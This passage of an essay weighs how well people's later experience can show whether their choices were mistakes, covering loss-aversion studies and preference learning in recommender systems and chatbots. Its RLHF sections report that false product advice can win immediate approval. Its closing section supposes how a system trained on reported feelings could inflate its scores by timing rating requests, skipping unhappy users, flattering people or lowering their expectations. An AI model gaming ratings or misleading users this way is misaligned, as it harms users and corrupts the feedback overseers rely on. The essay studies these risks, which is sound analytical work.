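- that the record of her feelings covers everything that differs between the journeys, including the sleep she would lose if the train left forty minutes earlier

The cold-water experiment is the clearest case of error because it comes close to meeting all four conditions, whereas most everyday choices fail at least one.

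### Bad luck and disappointment

Imagine a coin toss that adds 30 to a woman's total utility if she wins and takes away 10 if she loses. On average, the toss is worth

½ × 30 − ½ × 10 = +10,

so she does well to accept. If she then loses, she is 10 worse off than if she had declined, but she hasn't made a mistake. Over a hundred such tosses, the chance that she would end up behind is less than one in a million, so a shortfall across that many choices would need some explanation other than luck. Equally, a man who accepts a terrible bet and wins has made an error, although he has no shortfall to show for it.

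Disappointment is weak evidence of error too. Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats, and living in either would be worth 5 to her. Her forecast for each flat is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. She takes the flat with the higher forecast. Three times out of four, at least one of the flats looks like a 7, and otherwise both look like a 3. The flat she chooses therefore has an average forecast of

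¾ × 7 + ¼ × 3 = 6,

but it is worth only 5. She will tend to be disappointed even though her forecasts are right on average and the other flat is no better. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. To find an error, a researcher has to compare what people got with what they would have got otherwise, not with what they expected.

A shortfall also may not show faulty reasoning if the people choosing could not have predicted it. A researcher with records from thousands of people may foresee that a choice will turn out badly when nobody making it could have known. Those people would gain by choosing differently, and telling them the result might be enough to change their choice. Someone who already knows the result and still chooses the worse option needs a different kind of help, if any.

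### The option nobody lived through

Someone who chooses one job over another never finds out how the other would have felt. Comparing her with people who took the other job doesn't reliably show this either, because they may have taken it for reasons that also make them enjoy it more. For instance, people who feel better after leaving a job may be the ones who had the most to gain from leaving.

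Random assignment removes this problem, as in the colonoscopy and Facebook trials. Steven Levitt applied it to larger decisions in *Heads or Tails* (2021). He recruited people who could not decide whether to make a change, such as leaving a job or a partner, and had them toss a coin. Those whose coin came up for the change were more likely to make it, and they were happier six months later than the others. If people hesitate because two options look equally good, and they judge well, the options should work out about equally well on average. The result suggests that people who hesitate are too cautious. But participants knew how their coin had landed when they reported their happiness, and the finding doesn't extend to people who have already made up their minds.

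A randomized trial also measures only an average effect. Suppose leaving a social network would add 3 to the total utility of half its users and take 2 from the other half. The average effect of leaving is +0.5, but half the users are right to stay. A researcher who knew only the average could conclude that some users were wrong to stay, but not which ones.

Having each person live through both options solves that problem, because each person's two experiences can be compared directly. The first experience may affect the second, so researchers usually vary the order, as they did with the cold water. This works well when the options are short and have little lasting effect. The nurse could drive for two weeks and take the train for two weeks. The method can't test the choice to have a child, because nobody can live the same decade both with and without one.

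### How much losses weigh and how much they hurt

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In a simple model, a person accepts an even chance of winning *G* or losing *L* if

*G* > λ*L*,

where λ is the weight of losses relative to gains. Many people refuse such a bet unless they could win about twice what they could lose, which makes λ about 2. If losing £10 feels twice as bad as winning £10 feels good, they are choosing well. If it doesn't, they are turning down bets that would improve their feelings on average, and costing themselves money as well.

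In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006), Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues compared people's predicted feelings with their actual ones. They gave 51 students $5 each, then tossed a coin to decide whether each student won another $5 or lost $3. Of 21 people the researchers had asked beforehand, 16 would not take this bet. The students expected losing $3 to change their mood more than winning $5. The winners felt about as good as they had predicted, but the losers felt better than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later. Many of the losers were thinking that they still had $2 more than they came with.

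In another experiment by Kermer and colleagues, some people won $4 in a guessing game and others lost $4, and the winners were no happier than the losers over the next two minutes. With only about a dozen people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The money also came from the researchers, who acknowledge that losers could easily console themselves with the $2 profit they still had. They reply that participants failed to foresee how much they would use this consolation. That is a fair defence of the claim about forecasts, but someone who loses part of her own wages doesn't have the same consolation.

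Kahneman was among the researchers who suspected that the rating scales were at fault. *Comparing Gains and Losses* (McGraw, Larsen and colleagues, 2010) argues that people judge losses against other losses and gains against other gains. A 4 on the unpleasant side of a scale may then represent a stronger feeling than a 4 on the pleasant side, much as a "tall" adult is taller than a "tall" child. *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking in Judged Emotions* (Mellers, Yin and Berman, 2021) describes how McGraw and colleagues asked people to imagine an even chance of winning or losing $200. On a scale from negative to positive, people rated the win and the loss as almost equally strong. But when they compared the two directly, most said that the loss would be more intense, and these comparisons predicted whether they would accept the bet better than the ratings did.

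The direct comparison may well capture what people consider when they choose, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better measure of how losses feel. These participants neither won nor lost anything, so they could only forecast their feelings, and a forecast can influence a choice and still be wrong.

Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, used real stakes of between £0.20 and £12. In one task, 56 people repeatedly picked one of two shapes, won or lost money, and rated their feelings before or after learning the result. The ratings fitted a curve in which a gain of *x* pounds feels like

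*F*(*x*) = β*x*^ρ

and a loss of the same amount feels like −β*x*^ρ. For feelings after the result, ρ averaged 0.425, so winning £10 felt only about a third better than winning £5 (2^0.425 ≈ 1.34). Gains and losses had equally strong effects on feeling. The same people also chose between gambles and certain amounts. When a gamble combined a possible win with a possible loss, feelings about the loss had more influence on the choice than feelings about the win.

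On this evidence, loss aversion arises when people combine their feelings into a decision. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the possible loss attracts more attention when both outcomes are in view. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) note in a review that how happy people feel after winning or losing is unrelated to how loss averse their choices are. If loss-averse people were simply protecting themselves from unusually painful losses, the two should be related.

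### Dividing a choice weight of 2

Suppose a woman gives losses twice the weight of gains when she chooses. Let *r* be how bad it feels to lose £10 divided by how good it feels to win £10. Her feelings justify a weight of only *r*, so the remaining 2 − *r* is excess. She will accept a 50–50 bet that risks £10 only if she could win more than £20, although any win above 10*r* pounds would improve her feelings on average.

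| Felt ratio *r* | Excess weight | Even bets against a £10 loss that she gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Refuses wins of £10 to £20 |
| 1.67 | 0.33 | Refuses wins of £16.70 to £20 |
| 2 | 0 | None |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | Accepts wins of £20 to £25 |

In the last row, losses hurt her even more than her choices imply, so she takes too many risks.

The division assumes that feelings are proportional to amounts of money, but the curve from Charpentier and colleagues contradicts this. If winning £20 feels only 1.34 times as strong as losing £10, a woman who is indifferent to that bet weights feelings about losses 1.34 times as heavily as feelings about gains, rather than twice as heavily. She still refuses bets that would make her feel better on average, but a much smaller bias is enough to explain her refusals.

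The felt ratio also depends on where the researcher puts zero. Mellers and colleagues report ratings from 151 people who imagined winning or losing $200. On a scale from −5 to +5, the average was 4.26 for the win and −3.54 for the loss. Measured from the middle of the scale, the ratio is 3.54 ÷ 4.26 = 0.83, so the gain appears stronger. But people already felt mildly good before the imagined bet, with an average rating of 1.34. Measured from that baseline, the loss changes the rating by 4.88 and the gain changes it by 2.92, a ratio of 1.67.

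The pattern reversed when the starting point was unpleasant. People who imagined earning $60,000 expected a $10,000 pay cut to change their feelings about 2.5 times as much as a $10,000 rise. For people who imagined earning $20,000, the cut had only about a third of the effect of the rise. Yet most people who compared the changes directly said the loss would be more intense at both salaries. A researcher could therefore find either a large excess or none at all, depending on which method she trusted.

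Whether losses affect people more than gains also depends on the stakes. Mukherjee, Sahay and colleagues (2017), in *Is loss-aversion magnitude-dependent?*, asked 59 people in India to compare imagined wins and losses of the same amount. At 5 rupees, 78 percent said that winning and losing would affect them equally. At 500 rupees, 65 percent said the loss would affect them more and 25 percent said the gain would. When another group imagined 500 rupees as a change in the price of something that cost 5,100, losses no longer had more impact than gains. Harinck, Van Dijk and colleagues (2007), in *When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses*, found that small gains had more impact than small losses, perhaps because people can easily talk themselves out of minding a small loss.

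Circumstances can change the ratio even when the amount stays the same. The eight studies in *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast*, with 4,999 participants, found that comparisons affect people's feelings about bad outcomes more than their feelings about good ones. Losing £10 might hurt less if a friend has lost £100, while winning £10 feels only slightly less good if a friend has won £100. To divide a choice weight properly, researchers would have to measure choices and feelings for the same people, amounts and circumstances.

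The choice weight isn't always 2, either. In an experiment described in *Losses as modulators of attention* (Yechiam and Hochman, 2012), people chose 60 times between two unmarked buttons. One button won or lost 1 point with equal probability, and the other won or lost 2. Loss-averse people should have preferred the first button, but participants chose it only 54 percent of the time, which was close to indifference. Their pupils still widened more and their hearts beat faster after losses than after equal gains. Yechiam and Hochman conclude that losses make people pay more attention to the task without making them give losses extra weight. They also point out that caution about large sums can look like loss aversion. A woman who won't risk £20,000 on a coin toss may need her present savings much more than another £20,000.

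The last assumption is that *r* covers everything that follows from the loss. A rating two minutes after a coin toss leaves out later effects, such as a dinner the person can no longer afford. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to capturing these effects, using survey data from 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in Britain. Falls in income changed people's well-being more than equal rises did, even after the analysis allowed for the smaller effect of an extra pound on a richer person. Boyce and colleagues reject the idea that loss aversion is only a mistake about future feelings. Income can fall because of illness or redundancy, which also harm well-being in other ways, but the result makes it risky to extend Kermer and colleagues' conclusion from $3 to a year's salary.

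The evidence therefore supports calling a refusal to bet an error mainly when the bet is small and favourable and the person could take similar bets many times. Refusing such bets costs her money over the years, and losing one probably hurts less than she expects. She may dislike gambling or want to avoid blaming herself, but these are feelings too, so a complete record of her experience would include them. Her caution about large losses may reflect how much she would actually suffer.

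### Steep discounting

Discounting raises a different difficulty, because evidence hardly affects the verdict. Total utility counts pleasure equally whenever it occurs, so by the experienced-utility test, a man who prefers 6 units of pleasure tonight to 10 next month is making an error. Once a researcher knows the two totals, no other fact about the man could change this result. Anyone who thinks people may reasonably care more about the near future will reject this equal weighting rather than conclude that the man is mistaken.

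Most evidence of impatience also concerns money, not pleasure. A man who takes £100 today instead of £130 next month may need the money now to pay his rent and avoid four weeks of threatening letters. The smaller sum could then give him more total utility. Or he may doubt that the larger sum will arrive. If a pleasure worth 10 has a 55 percent chance of happening, it is worth 5.5 on average, so choosing a certain 6 is sensible even for someone who does not discount the future.

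A charge of error is stronger when the person misjudges how they will feel later. Suppose a student gains 2 units from staying up an extra hour to watch videos, then loses 1 unit in each of the next day's eight working hours, for a net loss of 6. If he knows this and doesn't care enough about tomorrow, calling his choice an error assumes time neutrality. If he tells himself every night that he'll be fine the next day, and he never is, even people who accept discounting can recognize his mistake.

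### Choosing the serious film

Sometimes people choose the less enjoyable option on purpose. Suppose a woman can spend two hours watching either a comedy or a documentary about a famine her grandparents survived. She would experience the comedy at +4 an hour and the documentary at −1 an hour. She may have seen many films of both kinds, and she correctly expects the documentary to give her a total of −2 instead of +8. She picks it anyway because she wants to understand what happened to her family.

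A defender of the test could look for later benefits, such as a conversation with her mother that both of them treasure. If the feelings from those benefits added up to more than 10, there would be no shortfall. But the woman might choose the documentary even if she expected no such benefit, so this reply misses her reason. Her choice would look mistaken if she had expected to enjoy the film, or if she kept falling asleep in documentaries and learned nothing. An investigator could tell these cases apart by asking her in advance what she expected to feel and what she wanted from the evening.

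A rule of always trusting the choice people make in advance would sometimes conflict with the experienced-utility test. When people choose fruit as a snack in advance, that choice often looks wiser because fruit is better for them later. But in 1999, Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman found that people tended to pick light films to watch the same day and more serious ones for later days, and the film chosen on the day may well be more enjoyable.

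### Other ways to identify a mistake

Economists often call a choice a mistake if it violates the axioms of rational choice, a criterion that Matthew Adler discussed in 2016. It requires no measurement of feeling and can detect inconsistencies that aren't obvious. For example, Matthew Rabin (2000) considered someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich or poor she was. Under expected utility theory, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, even a billion dollars. If she would accept the second bet, as almost anybody would, her preferences are inconsistent. But the inconsistency doesn't show which preference to change.

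Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the standard but let economists discard choices that people made while demonstrably misunderstanding their options. They have used the example of American visitors to London who look left, step off the kerb and get hit by a car coming from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. So if an employee chooses fruit a week ahead and chocolate on the day, neither counts as better unless somebody can show that he misunderstood one of the choices. This rule protects people from meddling, but it often leaves economists unable to tell which option is better.

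A third approach is to ask people whether they stand by their choices. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, had participants say which axioms they wanted their decisions to follow, then choose between lotteries. When the choices broke a rule a participant had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let the participant reconsider. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. The charge of error is easy to accept here because the chooser makes it. However, participants might revise because they think the experimenter wants them to, and reconsidering doesn't help people who have wrongly forecast a feeling if nobody tells them the forecast is wrong.

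| | Repeating the long cold-water trial | Always refusing small favourable bets | Steep discounting | The documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less total utility | Error | Error if losses feel less bad than her choices imply | Error | Error, unless her other aim counts |
| Violation of axioms | No error from this choice alone | Error if it conflicts with her choices about large sums | Error only if her preferences conflict over time | No error |
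| Demonstrable misunderstanding | Error if he mistook which trial was longer | Error if she misjudged the odds | No error, or no answer if her choices conflict | No error |
| Wish to revise | Error if he would switch after seeing both records | Error if she would switch after seeing the likely results of many bets | May depend on when somebody asks her | No error |

The tests agree most readily when someone lacks a plain fact. The amnesic patient with the two toasters, for instance, misunderstands his options and would presumably change his choice if somebody told him about the shocks. Every test except the axioms detects the problem. In the documentary case, only the experienced-utility test finds an error. That disagreement is a good reason to check whether the person had another goal before concluding that the choice was a mistake.

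Records of experience can also help the other tests. If a man predicts that he will rate his long commute +1, and his ratings average −3 over a year, he has misunderstood what he chose. Under Bernheim and Rangel's approach, a researcher could then discard the choice, provided a wrong forecast of feeling counts as a misunderstanding. Or the researcher could show him the figures and ask whether he wants to reconsider.

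Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2008), in *Choices, Situations, and Happiness*, also combine the two kinds of evidence. They argue that choices can reveal most mistakes if economists interpret them with a theory of how people go wrong. Someone who pays extra to bet on tails after three heads in a row, for example, evidently believes that tails is due, since there is no reason to think he loves tails. But choices can't reveal preferences between situations that people never get to choose between. For these, Kőszegi and Rabin propose using happiness data that economists have calibrated against choices.

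Suppose a man's choices show that he would pay £20 a month for a shorter walk to the bus, and his happiness ratings imply the same price. The ratings have passed a check, so an economist might use them to put a price on aircraft noise, even though the man has never had a choice of flight paths. The check works only if he judged the walk correctly. If his ratings had implied £5 instead, the economist would need to find out whether the man had overestimated how much the walk bothered him, valued the extra time for some other reason, or used the rating scale unevenly.

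## Later experience as a standard for systems that learn preferences

A preference learner is a computer system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. It usually does this without asking them, whereas an economist who finds a gap between a man's choices and his happiness ratings can ask him about it. A video site, for example, records what each user watches and offers more of the same. If some of that watching is a mistake, the site will encourage it along with the watching the user enjoys. Reports of how people later felt might help separate the two.

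### Why choices alone are not enough

Suppose a video site's home page offers a user a feed of short clips (A) or a full-length programme (B), and she picks A on 80 percent of evenings. Statisticians often describe such choices by their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. Here it is

ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39.

A simple model treats this number as a sum:

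log-odds of choosing A = preference for A + bias towards A.

The bias might come from the page itself, which puts the clips at the top. Many different users would make the same choices:

| Preference for A | Bias towards A | Log-odds | Chooses A now | Would choose A without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 80% | 67% |
| −0.5 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 80% | 38% |

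The user in the last row prefers the programme, and a site that gives her more clips makes her evenings worse. Watching her for another year would let the site estimate the 80 percent more precisely, but it wouldn't show which row she belongs in.

The site could experiment by moving the clips to the bottom of the page. If her bias comes entirely from position and is equally strong in the other direction, her log-odds fall to −0.5 − 1.89 = −2.39, and she picks the clips only 8 percent of the time. The average of 1.39 and −2.39 is −0.5, which is her preference. This method works because nearly everyone agrees that a place on a page is no reason to watch something. But she would also watch fewer clips if the site charged for them, and nobody would call her dislike of paying a bias. The experiment can show what influences her, but someone still has to decide which influences are reasons.

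Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They suppose that an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer explains this behaviour, π, with a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour, mistakes included. An explanation fits if

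*p*(*R*) = π.

For any reward function at all, some planner makes this true. The proof takes one line, because the planner could simply produce π whatever the person wants. Imagine a man who eats cake every night. At least three simple explanations fit everything he does:

- He wants to do exactly what he does, and he never makes a mistake.
- He wants nothing, and he acts from fixed habit.
- He wants the opposite of everything he does, and he gets it wrong every time.

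When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that this doesn't help. A programmer can turn any sensible account of a person into one with the opposite preferences by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner, which hardly lengthens the program. The three explanations of the cake are also among the shortest available. A sensible account is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each of the man's biases is and when it appears, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim without proving it.

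*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, compares the problem with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. A scientist can use either theory, but the choice of explanation matters to someone who wants to help the man with the cake, because one explanation supports buying him more cake and another supports hiding it.

In practice, nobody believes that the man hates cake. People regularly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A preference learner needs such assumptions too, and it cannot learn them from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

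Designers already build assumptions about how people choose into systems that learn preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which infers the preferences of language models from how they play games, values each action by what it would yield if the player chose optimally in all the remaining rounds. This assumption could mislead a researcher about a player who expects to blunder later. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a person comparing two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a long one well away from it. She may pick the long route because she doubts that the car can handle the cliff, although she would like to arrive sooner. In an experiment, they changed people's preferences between an agent's actions by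 changing what people believed about its abilities. A choice can therefore reflect a belief as well as a preference and a bias.

### What a report of experience would add

The experienced-utility test could provide one of the missing assumptions. Suppose the user of the video site rates each evening from 0 to 10, and evenings with clips average 5 while evenings with a programme average 6. If her preference depends only on how the evenings feel, then

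preference for A = *k* × (rating of A − rating of B),

where *k* is a positive number that converts rating points into log-odds. Her preference for A is −*k*, so her bias towards it must be 1.39 + *k*. If *k* is 0.5, she is the user in the last row of the table. Whatever *k* is, she prefers the programme and has a bias of more than 1.39 towards the clips.

The report is less informative if the ratings agree with her choices. Suppose the clips average 6 and the programme 5. If *k* is 1.39, she has no bias. If *k* is 0.5, she has a bias of 0.89 towards the clips, and if *k* is 2, she has a bias of 0.61 against them. To estimate *k*, the site would need other choices that it could assume were free of bias, and again somebody would have to decide which choices those were.

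Even the clear case must meet the same conditions as the case of the nurse who could take the train. The ratings must cover everything that differs between the evenings, and the user must have no other reason to watch the clips, such as having a sister who makes them. The evenings must also be comparable. She chooses a programme only one evening in five, and those may be evenings when she is well rested and would have enjoyed anything. The site could deal with this by sometimes choosing for her at random, if she agreed.

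A rating is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. A perverse user might always report the opposite of what she felt. The site therefore has to assume that ratings roughly follow feelings, but this is much easier to accept than the assumption that people never choose badly. For instance, onlookers' estimates of colonoscopy patients' pain agreed fairly well with the patients' own accounts.

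### A named term in a model is not automatically an error

Some researchers combine a formula from psychology with a neural network. The formula has a few parameters with familiar names, such as loss aversion, and the network captures patterns that the formula misses. Because the parameters are easy to interpret, designers may be too quick to treat them as a list of the user's mistakes and give her what she would choose without them.

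Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, show what a formula can do without a neural network. They simulated a robot that moves among pedestrians and learns from comparisons between its possible actions. In their formula, losses count λ times as much as gains, and a probability *p* counts as

*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^γ).

If γ is 0.61, a 1 percent chance counts as about 8 percent. All the users in the experiment were simulated. Some weighed risks this way, and others multiplied each outcome's value by its probability. For the risk-sensitive users, a learner that included the formula chose better actions than one that left it out. The simpler learner tended to mistake their caution about risk for a difference in what they valued. For the other users, the simpler learner did better, because the extra parameters only slowed learning.

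The formula can therefore separate how much a user dislikes collisions from how much weight she gives to a small chance of one, but it doesn't show whether that weight is a mistake. Tung and colleagues compare the learner's choices with those the risk-sensitive user would make, so the learner succeeds by serving her caution rather than correcting it. This may well be right, because a pedestrian who tenses up whenever a robot passes close by suffers from the risk even when there is no collision. If her ratings during these walks were no worse than during others, there would be a better case for treating the extra weight as an error. Similarly, a loss-aversion parameter of 2 is a bias only to the extent that losses don't feel twice as strong as gains.

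The unnamed part of the model needs the same care. Suppose a formula predicts that a woman always takes the cheapest train home, and the network learns that she pays more on Fridays. She may be too tired on Fridays to compare prices, or she may want to be home in time for dinner with her family. The network's correction improves the prediction in both cases, but an assistant that buys her tickets should overrule the Friday pattern only if the cause is tiredness.

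### Letting people try the options first

Letting people try the options before they choose can reduce the gap between choice and experience. Hui and Boutilier (2008), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, did this with a toolbar for PowerPoint. The toolbar predicted which text style a user wanted and offered between one and ten icons. A correct prediction saved several clicks, but a long row of useless icons wasted time. Hui and Boutilier wanted to know how much people valued different toolbars, and doubted that anyone could judge an unfamiliar one from a description.

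They adapted a standard method that compares a fixed outcome with a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0, so a gamble with a chance *p* of the best is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

If a user prefers getting a toolbar for certain to a gamble with *p* = 0.4, but prefers a gamble with *p* = 0.7 to the toolbar, the toolbar's utility for her is between 0.4 and 0.7.

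Thirteen people answered such questions from descriptions and screenshots. Another eight tried both options before saying which they preferred. They completed ten short formatting tasks with the fixed toolbar and ten with a mixture, in which the best toolbar appeared in a fraction *p* of the tasks and the worst in the rest, in random order. Hui and Boutilier report that this helped people understand the gambles and appreciate how a toolbar's benefits add up over repeated use. However, the procedure was slow because every comparison took twenty tasks. Hui and Boutilier also tested two faster versions, one of which approximated the full procedure well.

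The study had so few participants that it is better evidence that the method is workable than that it is more accurate. Like the cold-water experiment, it also recorded a choice made after an experience, not the experience itself. Someone who got the worst toolbar in her last two tasks might reject a mixture that had helped her in the other eight. Asking for a rating after each task would have shown whether people's preferences matched the sum of those ratings.

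### Rating advice after the outcome

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. Someone rating advice usually doesn't yet know how it will turn out, so her rating depends on predicted utility, and the advice itself can change what she predicts.

A hypothetical customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one is worth 10 to her, and buying one without 8K leaves her 5 worse off. One model has a 10 percent chance of being 8K. If the chatbot's answer reflects this, she expects buying it to be worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 on average, so she buys nothing and ends up at 0. If a false answer makes her 90 percent sure that the model is 8K, she expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, so she buys it and is delighted with the advice. Feedback collected at that moment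 favours the false answer, although it leaves her 3.5 worse off on average.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for feedback after the outcome instead. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so their method simulates them. A language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, learns whether the purchase met the customer's requirements and judges the advice. Because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, raising false hopes doesn't earn the chatbot a better rating. In simulations, ordinary training steadily increased customers' satisfaction with the advice but worsened their results, while training with this hindsight feedback improved both.

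They then tested the trained chatbots with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about products whose features were hidden. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, participants rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

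| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| "True utility" (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who had only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better. This result is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings when a system's own answers shape what people expect.

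The experiment by Liang and colleagues is much weaker evidence about experienced utility, because nobody took a television home or watched anything on it. They define "true utility" as 0 if the participant buys nothing, −1 if the product fails the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays £500 when a suitable television costs £400 scores 0.8. This measures whether people met an assigned goal cheaply. A real buyer might find that she can't see the difference between 8K and 4K from her sofa, and be happy with a television that fails the requirement.

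The later rating also followed a single clear fact about the product. Advice about a career or a divorce has consequences that unfold over years and depend on many other things. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of events. A simulation of how someone will feel in five years would be another forecast, with its own errors.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

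Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (December 2025) followed people's feelings over a longer period in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned each participant to one. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about themselves.

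The table gives the difference between the relationship-seeking versions and the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Advantage of relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Engaging, average over the month | +7.4 |
| Likeable, average over the month | +5.4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
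| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The advantage in engagingness shrank as ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the others rose by 0.19. Meanwhile, separation distress, which Kirk and colleagues measured by how sad people felt when conversations ended, rose in all groups, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern as a separation between wanting and liking, like that described in research on addiction.

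The evidence for wanting is indirect. It consists mainly of reported sadness and intentions, and no participant had to choose between a warm chatbot and a cold one. In the trial's one behavioural test, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. Forty-four percent did, but the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly overall.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends. Twenty-three percent wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. If the two trends were unrelated, the proportions in the study imply that about 28 percent would do so by chance. For most people, liking and wanting rose or fell together. The comparison between versions is more informative because assignment was random. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one,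 about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

Given these figures, choosing a relationship-seeking version would not be an error under the experienced-utility test. People rated it more engaging and likeable over the month, and still found it more engaging in the last session. They also felt slightly better (2.5 points) after talking to it, though this benefit faded.

The verdict could change over a longer period. If the two trends in engagingness continued in a straight line, the relationship-avoiding versions would catch up by about session 32 and then move ahead. They would not make up for their earlier deficit until about session 62, more than twelve weeks in. This is only a rough illustration, because people's reactions would probably level off before then. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation would still overestimate how much people will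 go on enjoying the warmer ones.

Ratings of the conversations also leave out the rest of the user's day. A user who misses the chatbot at work, or talks to it instead of calling a friend, could be worse off even if she enjoys every session. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks, and found no discernible difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. The relationship-seeking chatbots therefore made conversations somewhat more pleasant without clearly helping or harming users' emotional or social health over that period.

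### Regret and false beliefs

Data from real use show another way approval can mislead. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace her judgment about what matters or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations.

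In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got more approval than average. Users who leave ratings may not be typical, and the comparison doesn't show that the risky features caused the approval. People may also sincerely want to hand over some decisions. But training a system to win approval would do little to discourage such conversations.

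Users' later reactions revealed some of these harms better than others. Some users sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written and soon regretted it. A typical complaint was "it wasn't me". If the developer had asked these users for a rating the next day, the problem would have been obvious. But most users who had come to believe in a conspiracy and acted on that belief expressed no regret. Some ended relationships or lost money and still believed the chatbot had shown them the truth. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so, so their figures probably understate the harm.

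A record of feelings could reveal some harm that regret misses. A man who has cut off his brother over an imaginary plot may spend the winter lonely and frightened, yet remain grateful to the chatbot and rate its advice highly. His mood ratings would show that the winter was bad, but not why. If another man feels important because he falsely believes he has been chosen for a secret mission, no measure of pleasure will reveal that his belief is false.

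### How a system could raise the score without helping

These studies used later reports to evaluate systems or, in Liang and colleagues' case, trained systems on simulated reports instead. A system trained directly on people's later feelings would be rewarded for influencing the reports as well as the lives they describe. It might ask for ratings just after a favourite song, or stop asking people who seem unhappy. If it could affect mood directly, it might learn to flatter people constantly. They would feel better for a while, so their ratings could be accurate even if the system were giving them a poor version of Nozick's experience machine.

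Lowering people's expectations is a subtler way to improve their ratings. Recall the equation that Rutledge and his co-authors fitted to people's happiness during a gambling game, in which a payment feels better to someone who expected less. With the weights used earlier, 0.4 for expectations and 0.8 for surprises, a gamble that pays £1.80 on average adds

0.4 × 1.80 = 0.72

to a player's happiness if she expects £1.80. If a system persuades her to expect only £1, the average becomes

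0.8 × 1.80 − 0.4 × 1.00 = 1.04.

She receives the same money and reports being happier. She would probably notice in time that the gambles pay more than the system predicts. Users of a dating app might take years to notice that its predictions were too low, because they get few results and never see the matches they missed. An app that began with a run of unsuitable matches could make an ordinary one seem wonderful. Over a longer period, the same method would make people content with very little, which is the effect that worried Sen.

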